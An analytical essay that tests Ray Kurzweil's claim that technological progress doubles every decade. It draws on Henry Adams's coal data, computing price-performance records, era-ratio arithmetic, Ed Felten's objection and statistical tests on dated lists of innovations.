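# Testing whether technological progress is exponential: what a doubling every decade implies for the amount of change in successive periods

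## The claim that technological progress doubles every decade

Technology has changed faster in recent centuries than in earlier ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the rate of technological progress doubles about every ten years. Giving a doubling time makes his claim easier to refute than a general impression that technology is changing quickly.

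The claim is about the rate of progress, which is the amount of technological change per year at a given date. The amount of change over a period is that rate added up over the whole period. The two differ in the same way as a car's speed and the distance it has covered. A driver who has crawled through a city for an hour and just reached the motorway is moving fast but has not travelled far.

A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, is constant. Doubling every ten years means growing about 7.2 percent a year. After a century, or ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting value. If it instead gained a fixed amount each decade, equal to its starting value, it would be only 11 times its starting value after a century.

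Kurzweil's internet example shows why people miss exponential growth. In the 1980s the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. Both increases were fourfold, but the first added 60,000 nodes and the second 60 million. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, reports his remark that people look at short sections of an exponential curve and imagine straight lines. At 7 percent growth a year, an exponential curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line over two or three years, and telling them apart takes several decades of data.

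### Henry Adams and the coal supply

The idea of a ten-year doubling is nearly a century older than Kurzweil's essay. The American historian Henry Adams set it out in the chapter *A Law of Acceleration* (1904, in the Standard Ebooks text) of his autobiography. Adams used coal output to measure the speed of history because, he said, nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress that way. He wrote that world output doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". This doubling refers to the power obtained from coal rather than the tonnage, since he estimated that engines in 1900 got three to four times more power out of each ton than those of 1840.

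Later figures support his claim. According to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, world coal consumption rose from the equivalent of 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 to 207 million in 1880, doubling about every 14 years. At that pace, consumption grows about 20-fold in sixty years. With a three- or fourfold gain in power per ton, total power grows 60- to 80-fold, which is consistent with the 64-fold growth produced by doubling every decade.

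Adams's other check is much weaker. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean in a steamship of 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for each earlier decade and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes. But he derived the 234 from the assumption that power doubles every ten years, and he named no ship from 1835 to compare it with.

Adams admitted that he had no statistics for the time before 1800. He suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and for convenience applied a single rate back to 1400. He also estimated that "forces" had grown a thousand times or more since 1800, which is what ten doublings give, and expected that at this rate every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. His gauge is a flawed measure of technology because it would rise even if the world only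 built more of the same engines and burned more coal in them.

### What Kurzweil claimed

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the "paradigm shift rate", which he equated with the overall rate of technical progress, was "currently doubling (approximately) every decade", so that the time a shift takes halves every decade. He uses "paradigm" to mean an approach to a problem, such as making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip, and a paradigm shift is a fundamental change of approach. Equating the rate of these shifts with overall progress is a definition rather than a finding, so someone who judges progress by incomes or life expectancy has no reason to accept it.

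The examples behind the claim start with the first tools, fire and the wheel, which took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil added that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of the US population, whereas the World Wide Web took a few years. These examples mix the time needed to develop a technology with the time it needs to spread, and the two can differ. The web spread quickly partly because many households already had telephone lines and computers.

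Kurzweil repeated the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade in the 2002 remarks, in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) and in the 2005 talk. His more recent statements are much stronger. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, where he presented his 2024 book, he said that the next ten years would bring 175 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate doubled once in those ten years, they would bring only about 14 years' worth. In an October 2025 lecture, he was still saying that people fail to appreciate the acceleration (MIT News, 2025).

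### Why progress would feed on itself

Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds up because people use better tools to make the next set of tools more quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were using workstations that worked out many of the design details, and fully automated factories built the computers.

The 2001 essay expresses this as a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.693/(ab).

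Success then attracts money. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it. If spending N itself grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = abNW, and the percentage growth rate, abN, rises along with the spending. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth: growth whose percentage rate itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil made a slip in solving the equation. His printed solution has an exponent that rises with the square of time, which is a milder speeding-up, but the equation does yield the double exponential he was after.)

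Progress in any single method follows an S-curve: slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off as the method nears its limits. In the 1950s engineers made computing cheaper by shrinking vacuum tubes, until they could shrink them no further and still maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a strong niche in portable radios by about 1960, then replaced vacuum tubes in computers. Kurzweil expects such replacements to continue, because research money moves towards possible successors as a method matures. In his view, the overall exponential is made up of successive S-curves. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, the basis of Moore's law, to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

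The argument depends mostly on this last step. Sceptics of exponential forecasts often cite species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on relatively unbounded resources, namely its own growing stock of tools and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. That is a reason to think people will keep looking for successors to existing methods, but it does not guarantee that they will find one in time. To argue that they will, he relies on the record of computing, where a new method had taken over at least four times.

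The model also assumes that a given amount of computing power adds as much knowledge late in the process as early on, which ignores the possibility that discoveries get harder to make. Kurzweil considers the model's link between knowledge and computing power conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. This understatement might offset the omission. But the model does not imply a doubling time of ten years, because it does not fix the constants a and b, and other values would give a doubling time of three years or three hundred.

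### The record of computing

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. The machines ranged from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Kurzweil's line bent upward because the doubling time shrank. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

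In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard computation on 253 devices, a larger set than Kurzweil's, and his results agree with only some of Kurzweil's figures. He found a break in the trend around 1944. Between the late nineteenth century and the period 1900–1939, the cost fell by about 1 percent a year, whereas a doubling of price-performance every three years would require 23 percent. It fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to doublings every 1.9 and 1.1 years, and they fit Kurzweil's later figures well. His three-year doubling time for 1910–1950 looks at best like an average over a long flat stretch and the wartime arrival of electronics, though Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data from before 1945.

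Since 2001 the doubling time has stopped shrinking. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his machines gives a doubling time of about 4 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would give about 0.9 years by 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3. Its older study of graphics chips, the processors on which most AI runs, found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Rising prices are part of the reason performance per dollar has not doubled faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that from the mid-2000s through 2025 the speed of NVIDIA's datacenter chips doubled every 1.43 to 1.67 years at the numerical precisions most relevant to AI, while release prices doubled about every five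 years. Together these trends imply that performance per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years.

That is still very fast growth, but the percentage growth rate is no longer rising, and Kurzweil's description has shifted accordingly. In an interview with Science Friday, he called his computing chart "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means exponential growth at a constant rate. The 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939 that he now cites is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

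None of these doubling times is ten years, and the ten-year figure could not come from the computing record anyway, because that record measures the performance of one technology, while the figure refers to how often methods change across all technologies. By 2001, computer performance had doubled more than 32 times since the Second World War, with only a few changes of method.

### The comparisons between periods

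Kurzweil also compared whole periods of history with one another, and these comparisons concern the amount of change.

| Later period | Earlier period | Kurzweil's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 19th century (100 years) | the nine centuries before it (900 years) | more change in the later period |
| first 20 years of the 20th century | 19th century (100 years) | more change in the later period |
| 21st century (100 years) | 20th century (100 years) | almost a thousand times as much change in the later period |

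Kurzweil compared the twentieth and twenty-first centuries by measuring change in years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In 2001 he credited the twentieth century with about 25 such years, an estimate he lowered to about 20 in 2002 and 2004, and he expected the twenty-first to bring about 20,000. The totals follow from the doubling time and his assumptions about earlier decades.

Two phrases in Kurzweil's original sentence limit what evidence can count against him. The word "currently" ties the ten-year figure to the years around 2001, so a list of nineteenth-century inventions whose pace doubled every thirty years would not by itself contradict him. He also wrote that the rate of acceleration is growing exponentially, which implies that doubling times after 2001 should be shorter than ten years. A steady doubling every decade is therefore the least he expected of the present century,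 but it is a stronger claim about the past than he made.

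## From a doubling time to a ratio between periods

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years and the first decade brings one unit of change, the next three decades bring 2, 4 and 8 units. The first twenty years bring 3 units in total and the next twenty bring 12, or four times as much. The first fifty years bring 31 units and the next fifty bring 992, or 32 times as much. Each century brings 1,024 times as much change as the one before it.

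This multiple is the era ratio, the amount of change in one period divided by the amount in the preceding period of the same length. Nobody can observe the rate of progress directly, but historians can at least try to count what happened in each period and use the era ratio to test the claim.

### The formula

Write T for the doubling time in years and r0 for the rate at whatever date one chooses as year zero. The rate t years later is

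r(t) = r0 × 2^(t/T)

Adding up the rate from year a to year b gives

amount of change = (r0 × T / ln 2) × (2^(b/T) − 2^(a/T))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For a first period running from year 0 to year L, the second bracket equals 2^(L/T) − 1. For the next period, from L to 2L, it equals 2^(2L/T) − 2^(L/T), which is the first bracket multiplied by 2^(L/T). Everything else cancels, so

era ratio = 2^(L/T)

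The result also follows without calculus. Each year of the later period falls L years after its counterpart in the earlier one, and in L years the rate grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). For 50-year periods and a doubling every decade, that factor is 32. Since each year of the later period brings 32 times as much change as its counterpart, the whole period brings 32 times as much change as the earlier one.

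| Doubling time | Growth per year | 20-year periods | 50-year periods | 100-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2% | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 35 years | 2.0% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 70 years | 1.0% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2 |

Since r0 cancels, the test does not require knowing how much change any particular year brought, as long as change is counted the same way in both periods. The starting date does not matter either, so under steady exponential growth the ratio between the two halves of the nineteenth century is the same as the ratio between the two halves of the twentieth. If the ratio rises from one pair of periods to the next, doubling times are getting shorter, as in hyperbolic growth, where the rate would reach infinity at a finite date.

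Ratios for shorter periods multiply to give the ratio for a longer one. The century ratio is the half-century ratio squared (32 × 32 = 1,024), or the 20-year ratio raised to the fifth power (4⁵ = 1,024). If there is a gap between two periods of equal length, L in the exponent becomes the number of years from the start of one to the start of the other. The period 1980–2000 began 80 years after the period 1900–1920, so with a ten-year doubling it should contain 256 times as much change.

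All of this assumes change that can be added up, such as a number of inventions. Percentages behave differently, and Econlib (2005) published an interpretation of Kurzweil in which the percentage growth rate of productivity doubles every decade.

### From a ratio back to a doubling time

Someone who has counted the innovations in two periods can run the formula the other way:

T = L / log2(ratio)

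Here log2(ratio) is the number of doublings in the ratio. If the second of two half-centuries has 1.5 times as many innovations as the first, that is 0.585 of a doubling in fifty years, so the doubling time is about 85 years. The doubling time is 50 years for a ratio of 2 and 25 years for a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 means no growth. Below 1, the formula gives a halving time, which is about 155 years for a ratio of 0.8.

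Counting errors matter much less when the true ratio between periods is large. Suppose historians have overlooked half of the innovations in the later of two half-centuries. If the true ratio was 32, they will find 16 and infer a doubling time of 12.5 years instead of 10, which is a minor error. If the true ratio was 1.5, they will find 0.75 and conclude that innovation is in decline, halving every 120 years. To find 1.5 when the true ratio was 32, they would have to miss more than 95 percent of the later innovations and none of the earlier ones. Even a rough list can therefore be strong evidence against a ten-year doubling, but distinguishing slow growth from stagnation requires an accurate one.

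### How Kurzweil's totals add up

Kurzweil measures progress in years at the rate of the year 2000. By that measure, he puts the twentieth century's progress at about 20 years and the twenty-first's at 20,000. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by Edge, he added that the world would match the twentieth century's progress in 14 years and then again in 7, and that 100 years of progress at the 2000 rate would take 25 calendar years. He published most of the same figures in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006).

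A simple sum reproduces most of these figures. Suppose the rate of progress stays level throughout each decade and doubles when the next one begins, and suppose the 1990s already ran at the rate of the year 2000. The 1990s then contain 10 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the 1980s contain 5, the 1970s 2.5, and so on back to the start of the century, for a total of 19.98, or about 20. The 2000s run at twice the year-2000 rate and contain 20 such years, the 2010s contain 40, and the 2090s contain 10,240, so the twenty-first century totals 20,460. The first 100 are complete by 2025, with 60 in the first two decades and 40 in the next five years, at eight times the year-2000 rate.

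The sum applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Under smooth growth the rate is lower until then, so the sum overstates each total by about 39 percent.

| | Doubling in ten-year steps | Smooth doubling | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century, in year-2000 years | 20 | 14.4 | 20 or 25 |
| 21st century, in year-2000 years | 20,460 | 14,760 | about 20,000 |
| 21st century divided by 20th | 1,024 | 1,024 | almost 1,000, or 1,000 |
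| Calendar time for 100 year-2000 years | 25 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| Calendar time for the first 20 | 10 years | 12.6 years | 14 years |
| Calendar time for the next 20 | 5 years | 6.6 years | 7 years |

The inflation affects both centuries by the same factor, so their ratio is 1,024 by either method. The choice of method does change predicted dates. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress and converted it into 25 calendar years. With smooth growth, it would have been 30.

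Neither method produces the 14 and 7 years from a total of 20. Those intervals do fit his other estimate for the twentieth century, 25 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. With smooth ten-year doubling, that much progress would take 14.5 years to repeat and then 7.1 years to repeat again. He used the higher estimate in an interview, *The Singularity*, and said there that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. Kurzweil (2020) reprinted the interview unchanged in a selection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Smooth growth yields 25 for the twentieth century only if the doubling time over that century was closer to 18 years than 10, so the higher estimate may allow for slower doubling in the earlier decades. His figures therefore seem to come from more than one calculation, though the discrepancies are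 small compared with a ratio of a thousand.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, misread the 14 and 7 as the start of an endless series of halvings: 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75. By the fifteenth term, less than thirty years on, a twentieth century's worth of change takes about eight hours, which Bess called absurd. But that series adds up to 28 years, after which progress would be infinite, and a constant doubling time cannot produce infinite progress in a finite time. With a steady ten-year doubling, the intervals are roughly 14, 7, 5 and 4 years, and the fifteenth lasts a little under a year. Bess also objects that every real exponential process eventually exhausts or disrupts itself, and the arithmetic does not affect that objection.

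A smooth curve can also reach 20,000 if growth is slightly faster. Jim Fehlinger (2000) calculated one in a mailing-list post headed *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, after a friend asked him how the 20,000 years would be spread over the century. His curve grows by about 7.5 percent a year, which means doubling every 9.6 years. It gives 108 years of progress at the 2000 rate by 2030, 504 by 2050 and 19,420 by 2100. More than half of the century's change falls in the 2090s. Fehlinger also applied the curve to a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who expected computers like HAL, the thinking machine in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in "between four and 400 years". That range is equivalent to between 4.6 years and 54 trillion years of progress at the 2000 rate.

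### The same century in two units

"20,000 years" sounds impressive largely because of its unit, a year of progress at the rate when the century began. Under steady ten-year doubling, the total change in the twentieth century equals 14.4 years of progress at the rate of 2000, or 14,760 years at the rate of 1900. Using the step method, a person in 1900 who knew the doubling time could have predicted 20,000 years of progress for the coming century with just as much justification as Kurzweil had in 2001.

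The claim can therefore be checked against the past. After the journalist Dan Gillmor reported Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years from a conference, Shelton (2002), in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil*, proposed asking whether the previous century had brought 20,000 years of progress at the 1900 rate. But Shelton was 36 and felt he had no instinct for the pace of 1900, so he compared the last ten years with the ten before. The web, which arrived in the 1990s, seemed to him to have changed the world a lot more than the personal computer had in the 1980s, and he judged Kurzweil roughly right.

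Two successive decades are too short a span to distinguish these doubling times by impression. A ten-year doubling predicts a ratio of 2 between the second decade's change and the first's, and a 35-year doubling predicts 1.2. An impression that the second decade brought "a lot more" change is compatible with either. Over a century, the same doubling times predict ratios of 1,024 and about 7.

Fehlinger had looked back over a longer period two years earlier. By his curve, the forty years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. He thought of Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer*, written in 1956, which has household robots by about 1970. By the same curve, there had been more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate by 2000, yet people still cleaned their own houses. One late invention proves little, since nobody in 1956 knew how many years of work a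 household robot would take. Still, the big numbers looked "a little fluffy" to Fehlinger once he applied them to decades he had lived through.

Kurzweil's side has had trouble with the unit too. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil remarked that 20,000 years of progress is far greater than all of recorded history. If he was comparing 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate with some 5,000 calendar years, he greatly understated his own claim, because with steady ten-year doubling all of history up to 2000 amounts to only 14 to 20 years at that rate. The Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2005 talk similarly equates the next 90 years with "the last 10,000 years", when it should equate them with 10,000 years at the current rate.

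### Felten's objection

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, also found the 20,000-year figure plausible when he first read Gillmor's report and Shelton's post. In *How Much Progress?* (2002), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he calculated that 20,000 years of progress in a century requires about 7 percent more progress each year than the year before, or a doubling every ten years. The decade from 1992 to 2002 would then have brought as much progress as the whole span from 1,000,000 BC to 1992, which Felten wrote "just can't be right."

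The deduction is correct, because whatever the doubling time, the latest doubling period holds as much change as everything before it. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each number is 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones, and if the series had no beginning, each number would equal that sum. By the formula, all the change up to a given date equals T / ln 2, or 1.44 × T, years of change at that date's rate, and the next T years bring the same amount. Kurzweil's forecast follows the same pattern. In the Long Now summary, the next 90 years bring 10,000 years of progress and the next 100 bring 20,000, so the last of those ten decades brings as much progress as the first nine combined.

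The shorter the doubling time, the more absurd it is to claim that the latest doubling period contains as much technological change as all earlier history. If the rate doubles every 85 years, that period runs from 1917 to 2002, and a reasonable person could defend the claim by pointing to antibiotics, nuclear power, computers and spaceflight. If the rate doubles every ten years, the period starts in 1992. The spread of the web and the mobile phone and most of the work on the human genome would then have to match everything earlier, including farming, writing, printing, the steam engine, electricity, vaccines and the computer itself.

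Whether the equality holds also depends on what counts as progress. Felten took the word to cover human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and said he was not sure precisely what Kurzweil meant. The equality is true for some quantities. In Kurzweil's internet example, the last two years added three times as many nodes as all the years before. But Kurzweil defines progress as the rate at which fundamental methods change, and few people would say that half of all such changes up to 2002 came after 1992.

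The objection also holds for the twentieth century alone, without prehistory. In Kurzweil's ten-year steps, the years 1900 to 1909 contain 10/512 of a year's progress at the rate of 2000, or about seven days' worth. That decade produced the Wright brothers' first flight, the first vacuum tube and the Model T Ford, so the world of 2000 would have had to match all of that decade's progress every week.

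### If doubling used to be slower

Kurzweil can reply that the ten-year figure applies only to the years around 2001 and that doubling took longer before then. Felten assumed a constant doubling time over a million years, which Kurzweil never asserted.

His own examples rule out a constant ten-year doubling time over the last millennium. He estimated that a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and a few years in 2001. If the rate had doubled every ten years between those dates, it would have grown by a factor of about 10^30, and a shift in the year 1000 would have taken vastly longer than the age of the universe.

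Kurzweil's comparisons between periods of history limit how slow the doubling could have been. One doubling period produces as much change as all the time before it, so a century can produce more change than the entire past only if the doubling time is at most a century. The nine preceding centuries account for nearly all of that past change. His claim that the nineteenth century produced more change than the previous nine therefore requires a doubling time of about 100 years or less. Likewise, his claim that 1900–1920 produced more change than the nineteenth century requires a doubling time of about 20 years or less (more precisely, 20.5). Both limits assume that the doubling time stayed constant over the two periods being compared.

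Both comparisons could hold if, for example, the rate doubled every 100 years until 1800, every 20 years from 1800 to 1992, and every 10 years after that. The twentieth century would then contain 22 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, which is between Kurzweil's two estimates. The reply now helps somewhat, because progress in the first decade of the century rises from about a week's worth at the year-2000 rate to four months' worth, and the Middle Ages no longer have almost no progress.

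But the decade from 1992 to 2002 still holds half as much change as all of earlier history. Felten's argument would lose very little if his post said "half" instead of "equal to". This figure also assumes the case most favourable to Kurzweil, in which the ten-year doubling starts as late as possible. If it began in 1950, the same decade holds 95 percent as much change as everything before it. At any of these speeds, the distant past contributes so little to the total that assuming even slower doubling then barely changes the ratio.

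Slower doubling in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could reduce the decade's change to a tenth of all earlier change. If the ten-year doubling still held within the decade itself, the doubling time before 1992 would have to be about 100 years. Kurzweil could accept that only if he withdrew his comparison for 1900–1920 or held that progress slowed between 1920 and 1992, and he maintains that it sped up.

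Kurzweil's figures also conflict with one another. More change in one century than in the previous nine means an average rate more than nine times as high, and more change in twenty years than in the previous hundred means an average rate more than five times as high. Together they put the rate around 1910 at more than 45 times its average before 1800. Yet if "a few years" means three, the time needed for a paradigm shift fell only 33- to 67-fold between the year 1000 and 2001, so the rate could have grown by at most half between 1910 and 2001. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied it by about 550 over that period, and doubling every twenty years by about 23. Kurzweil could reply that more shifts now happen at the same time in different fields, so the amount of change grows faster than the duration of each shift falls. But he would then have to give up his definition of a doubling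 of progress as a halving of shift times.

The reply also creates a problem for the forecast. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years depends on the doubling time staying at ten years until 2100. If it had already fallen from 100 years to 20 and then to 10, there is no obvious reason for it to stop there. If it dropped to five years in 2050, the twenty-first century would contain about 237,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, instead of 14,760. The doubling time could have shrunk in the past and still stay constant in the future, but that needs an argument, and the feedback Kurzweil relies on, in which tools are used to make better tools, does not provide one.

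Most importantly, he can no longer use the long historical record to support the ten-year figure. If the doubling time was 100 years and then 20, the centuries before 1900 show that progress accelerated, but they don't support a doubling every decade. Evidence for that has to come from the late twentieth century and after.

The older record can still count against him, though, because his comparisons imply testable predictions. A list of inventions whose pace doubled every thirty years up to 1920 would contradict his comparison for 1900–1920, because those twenty years would hold only about two-thirds as much change as the nineteenth century. If growth was steady, the comparison requires the second half of the nineteenth century to contain at least 5.4 times as many innovations as the first. Whatever path growth took, it requires an average year between 1900 and 1920 to contain more than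 five times as many as an average year of the nineteenth century.

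## How a dated list of innovations can test a predicted ratio

Checking a predicted era ratio against history requires a timeline and a way to decide whether a mismatch is too large to be chance. A timeline is a dated list of innovations or discoveries compiled by historians or other writers.

The tester picks a list of innovations and two periods, works out the predicted ratio, and compares it with the ratio of the number of entries in each period. The list and the periods have to be fixed before anyone looks at how the dates fall, because it is easy to find a boundary that favors a theory. In *Long Waves*, a review of research on fifty-year economic cycles, Silverberg (2003) makes this criticism of the economists Kleinknecht and Solomou, who tested whether major innovations come in clusters by dividing history at dates based on the cycles themselves. Random events also bunch up, so boundaries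 drawn this way can pick out stretches that were busy or quiet by chance.

A list compiled for another purpose is safer, since its author had no ratio in mind, but it may not suit the test. Silverberg recounts that the economist Gerhard Mensch took data from a collection that its compilers never meant as a representative sample, and that recorded inventions more than innovations. The date of an invention is when someone first made it work, and the date of an innovation is when it came into use. If the delay between the two is constant, switching from one kind of date to the other moves every entry by the same number of years and leaves the doubling time unchanged, but a list that mixes them is harder to interpret.

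### How much chance can explain

The usual model for the timing of innovations is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at random moments, with an average rate that may change over time. If the average is 3 per decade, about 5 percent of decades will have none and about 8 percent will have six or more. Silverberg treats this process as the correct baseline for innovation counts and faults Kleinknecht and Solomou for using tests designed for data that follow a bell curve.

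Suppose two periods together contain N entries and the predicted era ratio is R. Under the model, R entries are expected in the later period for every one expected in the earlier period, so each entry has a probability of R/(1+R) of falling in the later period. The number of entries in the later period therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The average rate cancels out, as r0 did in the formula for the era ratio, so the tester does not need to know how many innovations a list should contain.

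Take a hypothetical list with 20 innovations in a century, 8 in the first half and 12 in the second. If the true ratio is 32, as with a ten-year doubling, each entry has only a 1 in 33 chance of falling in the first half, and the expected number there is 0.6. The probability of exactly 8 is

C(20,8) × (1/33)^8 × (32/33)^12

where C(20,8) = 125,970 is the number of ways to choose which eight entries come early. Including the much smaller probabilities of 9 or more, the total is about 6 in 100 million.

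| Doubling time | Era ratio for half-centuries | Expected in first half, out of 20 | Probability of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32 | 0.6 | 6 in 100 million |
| 20 years | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| 35 years | 2.7 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 70 years | 1.6 | 7.6 | 51% |
| no growth | 1 | 10 | 87% |

Twenty entries are enough to reject a ten-year doubling, but little else. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a split of 8 and 12 is compatible with anything from a halving every 60 years to a doubling every 24. A tester would need about 200 entries to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a ratio of 1.5 from no growth.

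The test can also support Kurzweil. If only 1 of the 20 innovations fell in the first half, that would be an ordinary result for a ten-year doubling, but the probability of so few would be about 1 in 2,000 for an 85-year doubling.

The figure of 6 in 100 million assumes that the list is a fair sample, but the chance that a list is badly skewed is far greater than that probability. Such a small figure rules out luck, so anyone who still defends the predicted ratio has to argue that the list is biased.

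### A list of famous patents

The *Online Appendix to "Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run"*, by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, contains a real list that suits the test quite well. They gathered about 250 historically significant US patents from online lists to check a measure of patent importance. The first entry dates from 1840, so the list covers three full half-centuries up to 1989. The last three columns show how the same 226 entries would be spread at different rates of growth.

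| Period | Entries | Expected with no growth | Expected with 35-year doubling | Expected with 10-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–1889 | 80 | 75 | 21 | 0.2 |
| 1890–1939 | 75 | 75 | 56 | 6.8 |
| 1940–1989 | 71 | 75 | 150 | 219 |

The first half-century has the most entries, but with a ten-year doubling it would probably have none. The list also fits a 35-year doubling badly.

The list is also relevant to Kurzweil's comparison of 1900–1920 with the nineteenth century. That comparison does not assume a ten-year doubling, but it requires more than five times as many innovations per year in the later period. The list has 31 patents from 1900 to 1919 and 98 from 1840 to 1899. Even if there had been no innovations from 1800 to 1839, the later period would have only 1.6 times as many entries per year as the nineteenth century.

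A list that stops in 1989 cannot test how fast progress was doubling around 2001. These counts may also depend a good deal on the habits of the people who post such lists online.

### Fitting a growth rate to the dates

Dividing a list into two periods throws away information, because an entry from 1851 counts the same as one from 1899. Poisson regression uses the individual dates. It assumes that the natural logarithm of the average rate follows a straight line,

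log rate = a + b × t

where t is the year, a sets the level and b is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, and the era ratio for periods of L years is e^(bL). A ten-year doubling means b = 0.069. For each pair of values a and b, a computer calculates how probable the observed yearly counts would be, and it keeps the pair that makes them most probable.

Ordinary regression would be a poor substitute, because yearly counts are small whole numbers. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) analysed a series from 1764 to 1976 in which no year has more than 8 innovations. The paper's fitted b was about 0.01, a doubling every 66 years.

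The method also gives the standard error of b, which shows how precise the estimate is. For 20 entries spread fairly evenly over a century, the standard error is about 0.008, so an estimate of 0.8 percent growth a year could easily be wrong by 1.6 percentage points in either direction. For the famous patents, grouped by half-century, the estimate is a decline of 0.12 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The fastest growth compatible with these data is about 0.2 percent a year, a doubling time of about 350 years.

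A researcher can add a t² term to the equation to see whether the percentage growth rate has itself been rising or falling, and so test for double exponential growth. Sine and cosine terms can pick up regular cycles.

The standard errors are too small if innovations are not independent, and they often aren't. One breakthrough leads to others, and a new industry produces a burst of patents. In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. Counts from innovation lists tend to have a larger variance, which is called overdispersion. Silverberg reports that it persists after researchers remove the growth trend. The standard remedy is the negative binomial model, in which the average rate also varies randomly.

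Suppose the 20 innovations in the hypothetical list really came in five clumps of four, with two clumps in the first half-century and three in the second. There are then only five independent events. If the true ratio is 32, the probability that two or more fall in the first half is roughly 0.9 percent, compared with 6 in 100 million if all 20 innovations were independent. Overdispersion therefore weakens the case against a ten-year doubling but doesn't overturn it. It could easily change the conclusion when the choice is between 1 percent growth and none.

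It also leads people to see patterns. In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested a merged list of basic innovations for several kinds of clustering. They found evidence only for the weakest kind, overdispersion, and their tests found no regular timing. De Groot and Franses later reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in the same data. They had tried 66 cycle lengths and kept those at which the fit peaked, without allowing for overdispersion, and two of the five cycles were not statistically significant in their final model. Choosing cycle lengths after looking at the data has the same weakness as choosing period boundaries that way.

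### How lists mislead

Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, believed that biological and cultural evolution are both speeding up, but doubted that counting innovations could show this objectively. He thought the counts might mislead because records of the recent past are better, there are more people to innovate, and nobody has an objective threshold for importance. His *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (1999) describes a simulation in which strings of bits evolve towards a moving target. Half of the bits only control whether the other half can mutate. Although these control bits had no effect on fitness, the share of them that allowed mutation rose from about 50 to 95 percent, and the population adapted more in each successive round. Turney expected history to show the same acceleration.

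Records improve over time, which adds entries to the later period and makes the era ratio too high. American patents are an extreme case. A fire destroyed all but 2,845 of those granted before the Patent Act of 1836, so a count of the surviving files would show a misleading jump in invention in the late 1830s.

Population growth also raises the later count, but whether that is a bias depends on the claim being tested. Kurzweil's claim is about the total amount of change, and having more inventors is one possible cause of faster progress, so the count needs no correction for population growth. Testing whether people have become more inventive requires dividing the count by population or, as Turney suggested, comparing the pace of innovation with the pace of population growth.

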